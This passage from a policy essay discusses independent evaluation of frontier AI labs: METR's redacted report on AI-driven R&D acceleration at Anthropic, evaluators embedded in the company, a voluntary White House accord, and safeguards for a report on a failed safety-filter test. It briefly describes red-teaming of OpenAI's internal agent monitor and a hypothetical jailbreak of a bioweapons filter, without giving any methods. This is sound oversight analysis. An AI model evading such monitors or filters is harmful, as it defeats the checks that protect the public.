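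METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could then disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

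### About twice as fast

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team did not fully agree.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025 it rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that this reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

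METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other factors 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

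### Why the evidence is sensitive

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the exact causes "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

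Even the published conclusions help a rival somewhat. They suggest that a leading developer roughly doubled its pace, mostly by using AI in research, without expanding its training compute any faster than before. A state short of chips might decide to use more of them for AI research assistants. It would probably learn from the redacted evidence where those assistants help most.

The unredacted report might be more useful to a thief than the raw data, because METR's experts had already picked out what mattered. Quist opposed most attempts to classify compilations but made an exception for this kind of expert selection. An inspection can therefore create a new secret even if the inspectors never copy the original files, and someone has to guard the report. METR is itself a target. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and they later probed METR's publicly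 accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its methods are worth more if competitors don't know them. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Redactions are sometimes lighter. In an earlier pilot, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how to build better models is probably harder to publish than evidence about whether existing models behave as intended.

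### What a reader can still check

Readers can compare METR's trend with public benchmark results, but only for released models. thezvi notes that, from those models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from the unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, it got a figure of 1.4. It offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

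According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also published roughly when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can test whether they fit the trend, but readers have no similar way to check the 80% estimate or the judgement about bottlenecks. The report calls the models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 instead of using Anthropic's internal names, so an intruder on the company's network couldn't find their files by searching for the published names.

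METR's access also let it check an earlier public statement. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but few readers would have guessed how close the factor was to two.

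METR said the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

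### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On October 15 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, separate from the assessment. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what the company and its evaluators understand about its systems.

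Anthropic is withholding the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six evaluators are also separated from their METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These are good precautions against leaks, but they make it harder for METR to notice when two developers have the same problem.

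Negotiations had been difficult. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The parties also discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Observers might prevent theft, but employees might speak less freely in front of them.

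Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

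### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (signatories listed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). Under the accord, an internal team and an outside auditor report to a committee of each company's board. On December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to have both in place by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

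On these terms, the government may learn little more than whether each company has met the deadlines. The auditor reports its findings to directors, who have no duty under this reporting line to pass them on to an agency. This avoids creating a new archive in Washington, but the directors answer to shareholders and may be reluctant to pay for a repair that would mostly protect other people.

The accord also gives nobody an overview of all six companies. If auditors at four of them find the same weakness in a supplier's login system, each company's board will hear about it separately. An audit firm that worked for several of the companies might notice the pattern, but it would then hold the kind of collection that the accord keeps out of government, and a foreign intelligence service could try to steal it.

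### Proposals that would let more out

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed regular disclosures about the use of AI to build AI, the subject on which Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. These disclosures would let the public follow the trend without waiting for a company to invite a reviewer. The risk depends on how detailed they are. A company could say how much faster its research had become without giving away much, but an account of which research tasks it had automated, and how well that had worked, would be close to the roadmap McCandlish described.

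Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A legal right of access would protect an evaluator like METR from losing its place for criticising the company. But officials who block a training run have to justify the decision, perhaps in court, and an evaluator's one-page conclusion might not be enough, in which case some of the evidence would have to leave the laboratory.

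The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that companies' voluntary sharing will weaken as it becomes more burdensome. Anthropic's conduct only partly fits this argument. The company dropped the check on its computing power and removed a great deal from the report, but it also gave METR wider access in October, shortly before its planned share sale. It had publicly promised that access a month earlier, so refusing would also have been damaging. The arrangement would come under more strain if a finding delayed a major release, which does not appear to have happened yet.

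Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested, with thezvi's support. Lawmakers could then read what the public cannot, but a congressional committee would also hold the evidence and could leak it. The list of nuclear sites that appeared online in 2009 had passed through the House of Representatives.

### Protecting one report of a failed test

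Suppose a developer tests the filter that should stop a publicly available model from helping with biological weapons. The testers try ten ways to get around it, 20 times each. One works 18 times, and the other nine never work. The report contains the prompts, the model's 18 dangerous answers, an explanation of the flaw and a repair date two weeks away. Until then, anyone who steals the report can use the method on the public model.

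An agency could ask for **fewer data fields**, as the industry urged BIS to do in 2024. A form might give only the kind of safeguard, the success rate of each method of bypassing it and the repair date. Someone who stole the form would learn that the safeguard had failed without learning how to bypass it. But officials could not tell whether the developer had fixed the underlying flaw or only blocked the testers' exact wording.

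The developer could also send **a summary instead of raw results**. A summary protects the same details and, if done well, can explain a problem better than a form. But the developer chooses the wording. It could truthfully write that the filter had stopped 91% of attempts (182 of 200), even though someone who knew the right method would succeed nine times out of ten. The public statement about a factor of two had a similar weakness. The agency could accept a summary only if an outsider who had read the full report confirmed that it was fair.

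In **a secure reading room**, officials could read the whole report on a machine with no network connection and leave their phones outside. The IAEA follows the same principle when it examines sensitive design information on a country's own premises. In both cases, officials can't easily compare one file with another. A reading room protects against intruders in the agency's network and against bulk copying. It works well for thousands of pages of chip designs, but the method in the report might be a single sentence that a reader could remember.

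If officials read the report in a room at the company, they need to know that nobody has changed it between visits. The developer could give them a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The hash would not reveal the report's contents, but it would not show whether the report was honest to begin with.

**Classified storage** would protect the agency's full copy better than an ordinary office system would, but it would not protect the developer's own copy. Warnings to other developers whose filters had the same flaw might also take longer, because officials would first have to write an unclassified version or find someone with a clearance at each company.

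**Cleared inspectors on site** could read the report, question the testers and repeat the test after the repair. Repeating the test matters because the company's repairs may otherwise go unverified. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. On-site inspection also avoids the need for a second copy. But the company has to trust inspectors who see far more than one report, and a foreign intelligence service may try to recruit them. A clearance reduces that risk but does not stop an inspector from later taking a job with a competitor.

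**A deletion date** limits what a thief can find later. If a developer files two such reports a month and the agency deletes the details after three months, it will hold about six sets of details at a time. Without deletion, it would have 72 after three years. The older sets matter because their methods may still work on other companies' models after the original repair. Once the details are deleted, the agency can't check whether a new failure has an old cause, unless it keeps a short record of each failure. The three months should start when someone confirms the repair. If they start at filing, the agency might delete the prompts before anyone has used them to repeat the test.

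These measures work best in combination. The table shows one way to divide the report among its readers.

| Part of the report | Inspector at the company | Government agency | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of safeguard and seriousness of the failure | At once | Within a day | After the repair |
| Success rate of each method | At once | Within a day | After the repair, as a range |
| Prompts that worked | Reads them on site | Only if other developers may be at risk; classified, then deleted | Never |
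| The model's dangerous answers | Reads them on site | Never | Never |
| Result of the repeat test | Carries out the test | At once | Soon afterwards |

Deciding where to keep the prompts is hardest, because the same method might work on a competitor's model. The agency could send the prompts over a classified network to cleared inspectors at the other companies, who would test them on those companies' models and report only whether they worked. The agency would learn which developers were vulnerable without collecting any of their transcripts, and could delete the prompts once those developers had fixed their filters.
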